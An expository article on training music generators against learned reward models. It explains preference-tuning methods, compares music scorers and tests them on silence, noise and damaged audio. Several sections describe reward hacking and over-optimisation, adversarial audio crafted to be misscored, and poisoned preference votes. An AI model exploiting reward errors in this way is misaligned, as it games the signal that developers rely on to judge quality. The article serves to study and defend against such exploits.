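# Reward hacking and adversarial attacks in music generators trained on preference models

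## How music generators are trained on preferences, and how that can make them worse

A music generator is a model that produces music from a text prompt, lyrics or another player's notes. Developers first train it to imitate a large collection of recordings. This makes its music plausible, but people may not like it, so many developers now train the generator further to get high ratings from an automatic scorer, called a reward model. The reward model replaces human listeners, who are too slow and expensive to consult on every clip scored during training. It only estimates what listeners would prefer, and its estimates contain errors. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score by exploiting those errors without improving the music. In an adversarial attack, an outsider deliberately exploits the errors with audio designed to be scored wrongly.

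### Two ways of making audio

Most current systems descend from one of two designs. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes both in a common notation. In a token model, a codec (a learned audio compressor) turns recordings into sequences of tokens, each an entry in a fixed table. The generator learns to predict the next tokens from the previous ones, roughly as a language model does with words. MusicGen, an open generator from 2023, uses 50 frames per second and four tokens per frame, so a 30-second clip takes 6,000 tokens.

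A diffusion model works on the whole excerpt at once. During training, developers add random noise to compressed recordings and teach a network to predict that noise. To generate music, they start from pure noise and have the network remove it in steps. Flow matching is a similar method in which the network learns which direction to move from noise toward music. In the simplest version, the path from the noise $\varepsilon$ to the clean music $h$ is a straight line, and the network learns to predict $h - \varepsilon$ from any point along it. WanSong, a song generator from Alibaba with nearly 25 billion parameters, uses flow matching to produce songs of up to five minutes, with separate vocals and accompaniment. Some systems combine two models, with a language model writing a plan and a diffusion model rendering it.

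Several preference-training methods need an explicit probability for each clip, which a token model gives and a diffusion model cannot supply directly. A diffusion model turns the starting noise into finished audio through a chain of smooth operations, so a developer can calculate how to adjust the noise slightly to raise the score. In a token model, the discrete choice of each token breaks that chain.

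### From votes to a score

The raw material for many reward models is the preference pair: two clips, usually made for the same prompt, with a label for the one that a listener (or an automatic scorer) preferred. To turn such labels into a score for a single clip, researchers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every clip a score $s$ and predicts that clip A beats clip B with probability

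$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A) - s(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 0.5 for A predicts that A wins 62% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights so that it assigns high probability to the choices listeners made.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.3 on its own doesn't show whether a clip is good. The probability also describes a population. A 62% prediction could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 62% of people love it and the rest can't stand it. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) nonetheless prefer comparisons to numerical ratings for music, because people use rating scales differently and their ratings drift from one session to the next.

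### Ways of using the score

The standard training objective has two parts. For a prompt $c$, a generator $p_\theta$ and a reward $r$, developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\,[r(x,c)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the clips the generator produces. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from a fixed reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the generator as it was before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the reference model, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

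Reinforcement learning pursues this objective by generating clips, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator makes several clips for one prompt. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each clip's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a clip's reward counts only relative to the others. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) tuned a piano model this way in *SMART*, with eight clips per prompt. If all eight clips are about equally good, the division can turn small and possibly meaningless differences in score into training signals as large as those from big differences.

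Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, give the derivation. The generator that maximises the objective above has a known form, $p^*(x|c) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\,(p^*/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, leaving a loss that trains the generator on preference pairs directly:

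$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^-|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-|c)}\right),$$

where $x^+$ is the preferred clip and $x^-$ the other. For diffusion models, which lack explicit probabilities, developers substitute a comparison of how well the network removes noise from each clip.

DPO doesn't use a reward model during training, but one may still have produced the preference data. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026), for instance, builds its pairs from automatic scores, so the scorer's mistakes carry over into the training labels. It drops ties and pairs whose scores are too close, then keeps the remaining pairs fixed throughout training.

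Three other methods need no reinforcement learning, and Kim and colleagues apply all of them with one frozen reward model:

- Best-of-N selection generates N clips for a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator itself does not change.
- Latent optimisation adjusts the noise a diffusion model starts from, by gradient steps, to raise the score of the output. Kim and colleagues take five such steps per clip.
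- Expert iteration fine-tunes the generator on its own best-scoring outputs. In their version the generator makes 900 clips and trains on the top 90. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) also uses expert iteration.

A generator can also be trained by sending the reward's gradient into its weights. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do this after a round of DPO, using a method called ReFL. They consider DPO better for a song's overall structure but noisy, because it compares clips without specifying precisely how either should change. ReFL does specify this, but it works only in the last, low-noise part of generation, so it tends to improve fine detail. They also describe it as more susceptible to being "hacked".

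### MusicRL and what followed

Before *MusicRL*, researchers had tuned music models by reinforcement learning mostly with hand-written rules from music theory, and on single instruments or written notes. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) was the first to tune a music generator on human feedback. It started from MusicLM, Google's text-to-music token model, and used three rewards.

Two of the three rewards were automatic scorers. One measured fit to the prompt as the similarity between the prompt and the audio, using MuLan, an encoder trained on paired music and text. The other was a model trained to predict listeners' ratings of acoustic quality from 1 to 5, where the raters were told to ignore musicality and judge only the sound. The third reward came from the preferences of public users. Google put MusicLM on a website that returned two 20-second clips for each prompt and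 let the user award a trophy to one of them, with no instructions about what to listen for. Keeping only users who had played both clips left 300,000 preference pairs.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those pairs predicted the user's choice 60% of the time on pairs it had not trained on, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the research team judged 156 of the comparisons themselves, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Comparable agreement for text summaries is 73–77%. Much of the model's error seems to come from people disagreeing about music.

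Listeners still preferred the tuned generators to MusicLM. Experienced raters compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters per comparison. Excluding ties, MusicRL-R, which Cideron and colleagues trained on prompt fit and acoustic quality, beat MusicLM in 83% of comparisons, and MusicRL-U, which they trained on the user preferences, did so in 74%. With ties included, MusicRL-R won 65% of comparisons, tied 22% and lost 13%. When raters compared the two tuned versions directly, they preferred each about equally often. The best generator was trained on the automatic rewards first and then on user preferences, and had a win rate of 87% against MusicLM.

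Cideron and colleagues then examined what had influenced the users' choices. Users chose the clip with the better MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with the better acoustic quality in 53.3%. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input hardly changed its accuracy, while cutting the audio to between three and five seconds lowered it from 60% to 56%. They conclude that prompt fit and audio quality explain only part of preference. This seems right, though the test is narrow. Both clips in a pair came from the same generator and the same prompt, so they may often have differed little in either respect, and with agreement near 60%, no predictor could do much better than chance.

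In the same study, a generator trained on acoustic quality alone began to get lower scores from the user-preference model after 10,000 steps. Training on the user-preference reward took fewer than 2,000 steps to reach over-optimisation, the point past which a higher score no longer means better music. Further training drastically reduced the music's fit to the prompt. Cideron and colleagues picked their final versions partly by listening, so the win rates describe generators whose training they had stopped in time.

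Preference tuning has since spread to most kinds of music generator. DiffRhythm+ and LeVo apply DPO to full songs with vocals, and *MuseCritic* (2026) uses GRPO to train a song generator against a scorer that writes a critique before giving marks. Among methods for diffusion and flow models, *DRAGON* (2025) learned an aesthetic reward from just 1,676 rated clips, and *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) combines several rewards. Others work on written notes. *SymphonyGen* (2026) uses GRPO to compare orchestrations of the same harmony, and *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with rules that a program can check. Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to live accompaniment. Hardly any of these projects has data like MusicRL's, which Google has kept private, and many rely on scorers that others trained for another purpose.

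### Why a higher score can mean worse music

Optimising an imperfect score causes two problems that are easily confused, though only one of them makes the music worse.

The milder problem is that picking the clip with the highest score also favors clips whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a clip's score equals its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. In units of the standard deviation of true quality, the score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 clips scores about $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5$ units above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a formula for this situation, in which the share of that gain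 due to true quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, here one half. The chosen clip is therefore only about 1.25 units better than average, and the other 1.25 units come from scoring error.

A perfect scorer would have delivered 1.77 units from the same 16 clips, and the noisy one needs about 100 clips to match it. Under these assumptions, the music still never gets worse, because a higher score always means higher expected quality, though by less than the score indicates. The assumptions are also fairly generous, since a scorer this accurate would rank 75% of random pairs correctly.

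MusicRL shows a gap of this sort. Training on user preferences raised the average reward from −1.5 to over 1.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 3 predicts a win rate of 95%, but the win rate with human raters was 74%. The comparison is loose because the raters were not the users and Cideron and colleagues selected a version from before the end of training, but the difference is in the expected direction.

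The more serious problem arises when optimisation leads the generator to produce audio unlike the clips the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are reliable, if at all, only for similar clips. For example, if the brighter recording usually won in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that brighter is better. That holds well enough over the range it was trained on, but the score may keep rising as the sound turns harsh. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes output into such regions with little training data, where superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. The errors there are systematic rather than random, so the generator can learn to exploit them.

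Over-optimisation differs from overfitting in the usual sense. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer reflects what people wanted. A developer who watches only the reward would think training was going well.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, using text. Asking people throughout training would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Then they optimised language models against the small ones and tracked the gold score. It rose, levelled off and fell, while the score under optimisation kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

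$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty's). For best-of-N selection the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gains have vanished altogether. They fitted the best-of-N curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it went on to predict the results at 60,000. Larger reward models gave a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell away more gently.

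Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to movement outside the training data, because well-behaved noise alone could not produce it. The curves also suggest why selection is a comparatively safe way to use a reward model. Best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of only $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 clips and about 10 for 60,000, whereas reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, so its divergence can keep growing. However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more of it for the same gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in DPO, which uses no explicit reward model. All of these curves describe text, so their constants should not be applied to music.

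### What the damage sounds like

In music, the damage takes several forms, of which loss of variety is the best documented. When Jonason and colleagues trained their piano model five times longer and removed the KL penalty, its reward scores rose further but its pieces became more alike. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports a similar collapse in live accompaniment, where the model was rewarded for chords that fit the melody. A model can earn that reward by playing a safe set of chords that fits nearly any melody, which makes the accompaniment dull.

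A generator can also come to ignore its prompt, as MusicRL did when it was trained too much on user preferences. Choosing among finished clips can also weaken the fit to the prompt, even without further training. *SCORE* (2025), a study of audio generation in general, found that picking the clip with the best production quality gave a worse fit than picking at random. A separate check showed this, even though the CLAP score, a common measure of similarity between prompt and clip, had gone up.

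Generic polish is harder to identify because each clip sounds clean and full and may have little wrong with it. Jonason and colleagues' tuned pieces had fewer pauses and more dynamics, and listeners enjoyed them more. But the pieces also often scored higher than recordings by professional pianists, which the researchers attributed to the scorer's limits. In *MR-FlowDPO*, predicted aesthetic quality rose while the output as a whole moved further from a reference set of real music.

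One would expect methods that adjust fine acoustic detail to produce noise and distortion. Chen and colleagues worry that ReFL does this, though they give no example. Excessive repetition is harder to identify as a fault, because music is supposed to repeat. Designers of the older rule-based rewards evidently expected the problem, since some of them included an explicit penalty for repeating a note too often.

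### Three causes

Bad output can get a good score for three different reasons. The most common is the generator's own optimisation, which has this effect without anyone intending it. The problem grows with the amount of training or selection. Researchers can look for it by tracking a run over time with a held-out judge, an automatic scorer not used in the training or selection.

An outsider who wants a track to pass a quality filter or climb a leaderboard can alter it until the reward model scores it too highly. This can happen even if the generator works properly or no generator is involved, so stopping the generator's training early would not help.

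Preference data can be corrupted before the reward model is trained. If someone has planted false votes, or an automatic labeller has passed on its blind spots, the reward model learns the wrong preferences, and it may predict the corrupted labels very accurately. Neither a KL penalty nor early stopping corrects the labels. A held-out judge trained on the same votes won't detect the fault either. In that case, developers can look for the fault by collecting ratings from new listeners and checking where the votes came from.

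## Choosing a reward model for music

A developer without a dataset like Google's 300,000 votes usually has to use a scorer that another team has released. Eight of these scorers appear repeatedly in work on music generation. They take different inputs and were trained on different people's judgments, or on none, so a high score can mean quite different things depending on the scorer.

### What the scorers measure

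The CLAP score and PAM use no human ratings. The CLAP score measures only how well a clip matches its prompt, which Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) stress in *MuQ-Eval* differs from quality. *PAM* (2024) computes a quality score with a CLAP encoder by comparing the clip with two descriptions, "the sound is clear and clean" and "the sound is noisy and with artifacts". If the clip's similarities to them are $z_1$ and $z_2$, its score is $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$, a number between 0 and 1. With only one description, the score did not correlate with listeners' ratings.

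Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Audiobox Aesthetics on ratings from 158 people, who scored about 97,000 recordings from 1 to 10 on four scales (*Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*). Only a third of the recordings were music, and none were synthetic. Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity and dynamics, while enjoyment is deliberately open-ended. Usefulness is how likely it is that someone could use the audio as source material, and production complexity is just the number of audio components.

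Two scorers handle full songs with vocals. *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 16 musically trained people on coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, clarity of structure and overall musicality. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) thought those dimensions overlapped too much, so for *SongBench* they asked professionals about separate parts of a song, such as the melody, arrangement and mix.

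MuQ-Eval is a small network on top of MuQ, a music encoder that SongEval's scorer and SongBench also use. It was trained on MusicEval, a set of expert-rated clips from 31 generators. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) built CMI-RM for prompts that may combine text, lyrics and a reference recording. They had an audio-language model label about 130,000 pairs, kept the roughly 110,000 where it chose the same clip after they swapped the order, and then fine-tuned CMI-RM on human labels.

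| Scorer | Input | Labels it learned from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | clip and prompt | none | similarity |
| PAM | clip | none | one quality score |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | clip | 97,000 recordings, three ratings each | four scores |
| SongEval's scorer | full song | 2,399 songs, four ratings each | five scores |
| SongBench | full song | 11,717 songs, at least three ratings each | seven scores |
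| MuQ-Eval | 10-second clip | MusicEval clips, five ratings each | musical impression, prompt fit |
| CMI-RM | clip, with optional text, lyrics and reference audio | 110,000 machine-labelled pairs, 6,647 human-labelled examples | musicality, prompt fit |
| TuneJury | clip, with optional prompt | 17,554 human-labelled pairs | one preference score |

Scorers tend to do better on data like their training data. On held-out SongEval songs, the best of Yao and colleagues' models correlates with the raters at about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Wu and colleagues had their own panel rate songs from generators held out of SongBench's training. On those songs, the musicality score from SongEval's scorer had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the panel's ratings, compared with 0.83 for SongBench. Some of that gap may come from the two teams defining musicality differently. MuQ-Eval's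 correlation falls from 0.84 on MusicEval to 0.50 on clips from the PAM study.

Comparisons in papers that introduce a scorer also need care. Zhu and colleagues compare MuQ-Eval's correlation of 0.957, calculated over whole generators, with 0.200 for Audiobox, but they took the Audiobox figure from another study of text-to-music preferences. Li, Liu and Wang (2026) ran Audiobox on MusicEval itself in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, and its enjoyment score correlated with the ratings of individual clips at 0.62.

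### TuneJury taken apart

TuneJury is a good example because Kim and colleagues published so much about how it behaves. It uses two frozen encoders. CLAP turns the audio and the prompt into 512 numbers each, and MERT turns the audio into another 1,024. A network with four hidden layers and about 2.8 million weights converts these 2,048 numbers into one score. Because the encoders are frozen, the team computes their output once, and training the network takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with ties labelled as an even split.

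The human labels come from four sources. AIME, a set of crowdsourced comparisons, supplies 12,480 of the 17,554 training pairs. MusicPrefs adds more comparisons by crowdworkers, and Music Arena adds several hundred votes from a public website where users compare two systems on a prompt they wrote. SongEval has ratings rather than comparisons, so Kim and colleagues paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least 0.5.

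TuneJury picks the preferred clip in 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs. Its accuracy is 90.8% on the SongEval pairs, which are easy by construction, and without them the overall figure would be about 68%. On AIME, its accuracy is 67.4%.

The margin between TuneJury's scores for two clips is a better guide to whether it has ranked them correctly than its average accuracy. When the scores differ by less than 0.13, TuneJury is right on 46% of 203 pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Its accuracy is 77% for margins between 0.95 and 1.22 and 97% for margins above 2.64, though the widest margins come mostly from the easy SongEval pairs. A developer who uses TuneJury to label pairs for DPO could therefore discard those with small margins. A cutoff of 0.5 would have removed 36% of the test pairs. GRPO, by contrast, can magnify small margins.

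The choice of encoder seems to matter more than refinements to training. With the same training data, replacing CLAP and MERT with MuQ-MuLan, a relative of MuQ trained on paired music and text, improved accuracy on four of five outside tests. Zhu and colleagues tried several more elaborate training methods on MuQ-Eval, and none helped noticeably.

### The scorers on a common benchmark

Ma and colleagues assembled CMI-RewardBench so that scorers could face the same human labels. It includes 1,340 votes from Music Arena, 500 pairs from the team's own CMI-Pref dataset and 500 rated clips from the PAM study. Kim and colleagues removed the Music Arena pairs from TuneJury's training data before running six scorers on the benchmark:

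| Scorer | Music Arena votes matched | CMI-Pref musicality labels matched | Rank correlation with musicality ratings, PAM clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval's scorer | 73.9% | 72.4% | 0.70 |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% (trained on this dataset) | 0.66 |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% | 0.61 |
| MuQ-Eval | 67.6% | 66.0% | 0.50 |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 67.4% | 71.6% | 0.54 |
| PAM | 67.1% | 66.4% | 0.61 |

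The top three are too close on Music Arena to rank with confidence, because sampling error alone is about 2.4 percentage points either way. Differences in set-up can change a score by more than that. In Ma and colleagues' own run, PAM matched 63.1% of the same votes, four points lower. PAM was trained without any ratings, yet its result is strikingly close to those of scorers trained on thousands.

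The benchmark has a more serious limitation for training a generator. Music Arena votes compare clips from different systems, one of which is often plainly better, but best-of-N selection and GRPO need a scorer that can rank several clips from the same generator. Wu and colleagues tested scorers on both kinds of comparison, using 100 sets of lyrics and prompts. SongEval's scorer agreed with experts 82% of the time when one song came from Suno, a commercial generator, and the other from LeVo. Agreement fell to 55% for two Suno songs and 43% for two LeVo songs, both consistent with guessing. SongBench scored 62% and 64% on the same-generator comparisons. Wu and colleagues also built SongBench and used ratings in its format, so its lead needs confirming elsewhere, but the drop in SongEval's agreement is large enough to be a concern when using its scorer as a reward.

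### How much listeners agree

Accuracies around 70% are similar to how well people did in one small test. TuneJury reports that two of its authors judged 30 of the benchmark's Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. One matched the vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. With so few pairs, 21 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

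On each of the four pairs where the authors disagreed, exactly one of them must have matched the vote. Given the three counts, the vote therefore went with them on 18 of the 26 pairs where they agreed and against them on eight. Some of those eight votes may have been careless. But the authors may also listen for similar things because they both work on music generation, while the voters were listening for something else.

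Disagreement among listeners limits the accuracy of any scorer. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of listeners would choose one clip and 30% the other. A perfect scorer always picks the majority's favorite, so it matches a randomly chosen listener 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen listeners agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A scorer can therefore match listeners more often than they match each other, even if it detects nothing they miss. On CMI-Pref, CMI-RM does about as well as human annotators. It matches 78% of the musicality labels, compared with 75% for annotators who redid the test.

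Disagreement of this kind probably accounts for much of TuneJury's remaining 28% error on Music Arena, though nobody knows how much. Better training could not remove that part of the error. A scorer that matches people on ordinary clips could also still be unreliable on the unusual clips an optimised generator may produce.

Averaging ratings also hides disagreement among listeners. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) notes that one group of listeners can value a musical feature that another group despises. If half the raters give a clip 5 and half give it 1, its average is 3, the same as that of a clip everyone rates 3. A forgettable but slightly more pleasant clip would score higher than both, so training on averages may push a generator away from divisive music. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that SongEval approximates a consensus of expert musicians and is not meant to capture personal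 taste.

A scorer for a single listener might be feasible. Zhu and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.76 with only 150 training clips and suggest building personal evaluators the same way. But they averaged ratings from five experts to get their labels, and one person's ratings would be noisier. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proposes inferring the criteria behind preferences from rankings instead of scores.

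### Known biases

TuneJury's score follows musicality much more closely than fit to the prompt. On the PAM clips, its rank correlation with listeners' ratings is 0.61 for musicality and 0.25 for prompt fit. Removing the prompt changed its choice on 169 of the 2,035 held-out pairs. It was right on 89 of those with the prompt and 80 without. This is partly due to the labels, since the MusicPrefs raters never saw the prompts and SongEval doesn't include any. Users may also care less about prompt fit than musicality. When Ma and colleagues predicted Music Arena votes from CMI-RM's two scores, musicality had a weight of 1.23 and prompt fit 0.20, although the two scores correlate so strongly (0.85) that the exact weights are unreliable.

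A developer can add a separate measure of prompt fit, such as the CLAP score, but which version of CLAP does better varies between datasets. The version trained for music matched 70% of human choices about prompt fit on CMI-Pref pairs without reference audio, compared with 62% for the default version. On the PAM clips, the default version did better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.29.

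TuneJury also underrates real music. Listeners in the PAM study ranked real recordings first for musicality, ahead of four generators, but TuneJury's average scores rank them third, behind two versions of MusicGen. The only real music in TuneJury's training data comes from AIME and is mostly amateur recordings that won 59% of their comparisons. A generator can therefore outscore real recordings that people would prefer. In Ma and colleagues' listening test, people consistently chose real music over generated clips, even when CMI-RM had picked the best of ten.

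TuneJury scores Music Arena clips that came with lyrics 0.44 higher than those without, which would predict a 61% chance of winning. Kim and colleagues suspect that this gap reflects which systems made the clips, because strong generators such as Suno and Udio produced most of the songs with lyrics. In OpenMIC, a collection of human-made music, clips labelled as voice are among TuneJury's lowest-scoring, along with drums and synthesizers, while guitar and piano clips score higher. This supports their explanation, because a general bias toward singing would have produced the reverse.

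Genre affects SongEval's scorer in particular. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, counted 1,131 pop songs in its training data, with an average rating of 3.50, and 67 jazz songs, with an average of 2.44. On a separate, genre-balanced set of real recordings, the scorer still gave pop about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5. The pop recordings might have been better, so comparing the scorer's choices with people's gives stronger evidence of genre bias. In CMI-Pref, people chose pop over rock 65% of the time, and the scorer did so 77% of the time. People chose pop over classical 68% of the time, and the scorer did so 81% of the time.

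Zhang and colleagues retrained the scorer to perform more evenly across genres, which raised its accuracy on CMI-Pref from 68.7% to 71.5% but removed only part of the bias. TuneJury has a different bias, giving jazz and folk some of its highest scores among tagged tracks and industrial and experimental music its lowest. Two developers who train the same generator with different reward models could therefore push it towards different styles without meaning to.

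A reward model with several outputs may measure nearly the same thing with each. Zhang and colleagues found that SongEval's five dimensions correlate above 0.95 with one another, so a rise in all five is little more evidence than a rise in one. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) used SongEval's scorer as its baseline and added test songs that are each weak in only one dimension, such as a memorable song that lacks coherence, to see whether newer scorers can tell the dimensions apart.

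One of Audiobox's four scores, production complexity, has little to do with preference. On AIME's 1,560 test pairs, choosing the clip with the higher complexity score matched listeners' choices 50.0% of the time, compared with 60–62% for each of the other three scores. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between complexity and ratings on three of their five datasets. The score does measure complexity as Tjandra and colleagues defined it, but people don't reliably prefer music with more components. A reward that sums all four scores would therefore encourage a generator to add instruments.

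Reward models that use short listening windows can miss a song's form. Audiobox scores a recording in separate ten-second blocks and averages the results, so shuffling the blocks would not change the score. MuQ-Eval trains on ten-second clips, and TuneJury averages its audio features over time. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of window length by running CMI-RM on Music Arena clips lasting one to two minutes. It matched 64% of votes using only the first ten seconds, 76% using an average over ten-second blocks, and 81% using up to two minutes processed together. The differences were small on their own CMI-Pref pairs, perhaps because those annotators often decided early, with a median listening time of 13.5 seconds.

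A track's average score can also hide a bad passage. Kim and colleagues scored eight tracks with a sliding ten-second window. Each track's worst window scored −1.53 on average, compared with +0.03 for the whole tracks.

### Matching the scorer to the purpose

PAM or Audiobox's production quality score is probably enough for removing technically poor recordings from a dataset, and neither needs a prompt. TuneJury can also do this, as it scores plain noise far below music.

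TuneJury and CMI-RM's musicality score are the most natural rewards for training an instrumental text-to-music generator, along with a separate check on prompt fit. The main TuneJury release is for non-commercial use only, but Kim and colleagues also offer a commercially usable version. It uses only CLAP's audio features and has nearly the same held-out accuracy (70.5%). CMI-RM makes most sense when prompts include reference audio. On pairs with text, lyrics and a reference recording, it matched 82% of musicality labels, compared with 69% for a version trained without the prompt.

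For full songs, SongBench has the best evidence that it can distinguish between outputs of the same generator. SongEval's scorer is better suited to comparing different systems, preferably within one genre.

A held-out judge should share as little as possible with the reward model. TuneJury contains a CLAP encoder, so a rising CLAP score is weak evidence that training a generator on TuneJury worked. SongEval's scorer uses a different encoder, but it was trained on ratings that were also used to train TuneJury. CMI-RM has neither overlap, so it is the better judge here. SongEval's scorer, SongBench and MuQ-Eval are all built on MuQ and may well miss the same flaws.

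A scorer's published accuracy may not hold for a new generator, and it tends to drop on systems released after the scorer. Before training, a developer can generate two clips for each of 200 prompts, ask listeners which they prefer, and count how often each candidate scorer rates the preferred clip higher. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is too wide to show whether TuneJury or CMI-RM is more accurate but narrow enough to identify a scorer that does no better than chance.

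## Testing the reward model on silence, noise and damaged music

Benchmarks test a reward model only on ordinary clips. Before training a generator, a developer can also score audio for which the right answer is obvious. Silence should score below a song, and a song buried in hiss should score below the clean version. Other changes, such as turning the volume down slightly, should hardly affect the score. If they do, the generator can exploit them to raise its reward without improving the music. These tests cost little to run, and most need no listeners.

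### Silence, noise and single tones

Kim and colleagues gave TuneJury a set of 10-second inputs without prompts and compared the scores with those of 20 real clips from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music.

| Input | TuneJury score |
|---|---|
| Real music, 20 clips | −0.18 on average, from −1.39 to 1.05 |
| Silence | −1.05 |
| White noise at four volumes | −3.90 to −4.59 |
| Pink noise, brown noise (progressively more bass) | −2.32, −1.99 |
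| Pure tones at 110 and 220 Hz | −2.83, −3.03 |
| Pure tones at 440, 880 and 1760 Hz | −1.19, −0.50, −0.07 |

TuneJury correctly gives white noise a low score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an average real clip would beat the noise about 98% of the time. The score stays low at every volume, so TuneJury isn't simply penalising quiet audio.

The result for silence is less reassuring, because its score is within the range of the real clips. The formula gives an average real clip only a 70% chance of beating silence. The 1760 Hz tone even scores slightly above the average real clip, although a listener would hear only a steady whistle. Kim and colleagues suggest using TuneJury as a coarse filter for datasets, with a threshold set on the user's own music. That should work for noise, but a threshold high enough to remove the tone would probably also remove about half the real music.

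Jonason and colleagues ran a similar check on Audiobox Aesthetics before using it as a reward, with excerpts from 11 piano recordings. The enjoyment score clearly separates the recordings, which score between 5.96 and 7.60, from silence (3.24) and white noise (2.37). But silence gets 6.74 for production quality, slightly above a recording of a Mozart sonata (6.71), and 6.45 for usefulness, not far below the lowest-scoring recording (7.06).

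The production quality score is defensible, since silence contains no hiss or distortion, but it is a poor reward on its own because a generator might lose very little reward by leaving gaps in its music. This is a reason to test each output of a scorer separately, as well as any weighted sum of them.

### Graded damage

A scorer that recognises pure noise may still miss moderate damage, so the next test damages real music at several strengths. Kim and colleagues mixed white noise into eight real clips and restored the original volume. The average score fell from −0.10 for the clean clips to −0.36 with faint noise (40 decibels below the music), −0.72 at 20 decibels, −1.25 at 10 and −2.62 when the noise was as loud as the music. Clipping, which flattens the peaks of the waveform, also lowered the average steadily, to −0.31 when the peaks were cut to half their height and −2.43 when they were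 cut to 2%. Because these are averages, the scores of a few individual clips may have risen.

Zhu and colleagues avoided that problem when testing MuQ-Eval by counting how often the damaged copy of a clip scored lower than the original. They used 114 highly rated clips. A scorer that could not detect the damage would rate the copy lower about 50% of the time.

| Damage | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
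|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 97% | 84% | 52% |
| Added noise | 99% | 89% | 39% |
| Pitch shift | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| Tempo stretch | 58% | 49% | 46% |

The 39% for mild noise means that MuQ-Eval usually preferred the noisier copy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may associate slight noise with production effects in highly rated training clips. A result that far from 50% would occur by chance about one time in fifty, and this was one of twelve such comparisons, so the test needs repeating. If the result is replicated, it matters more in practice than TuneJury's preference for a high-pitched pure tone, because a music generator could add a little hiss with only a small change to its normal output but would have to change its output drastically to produce the tone.

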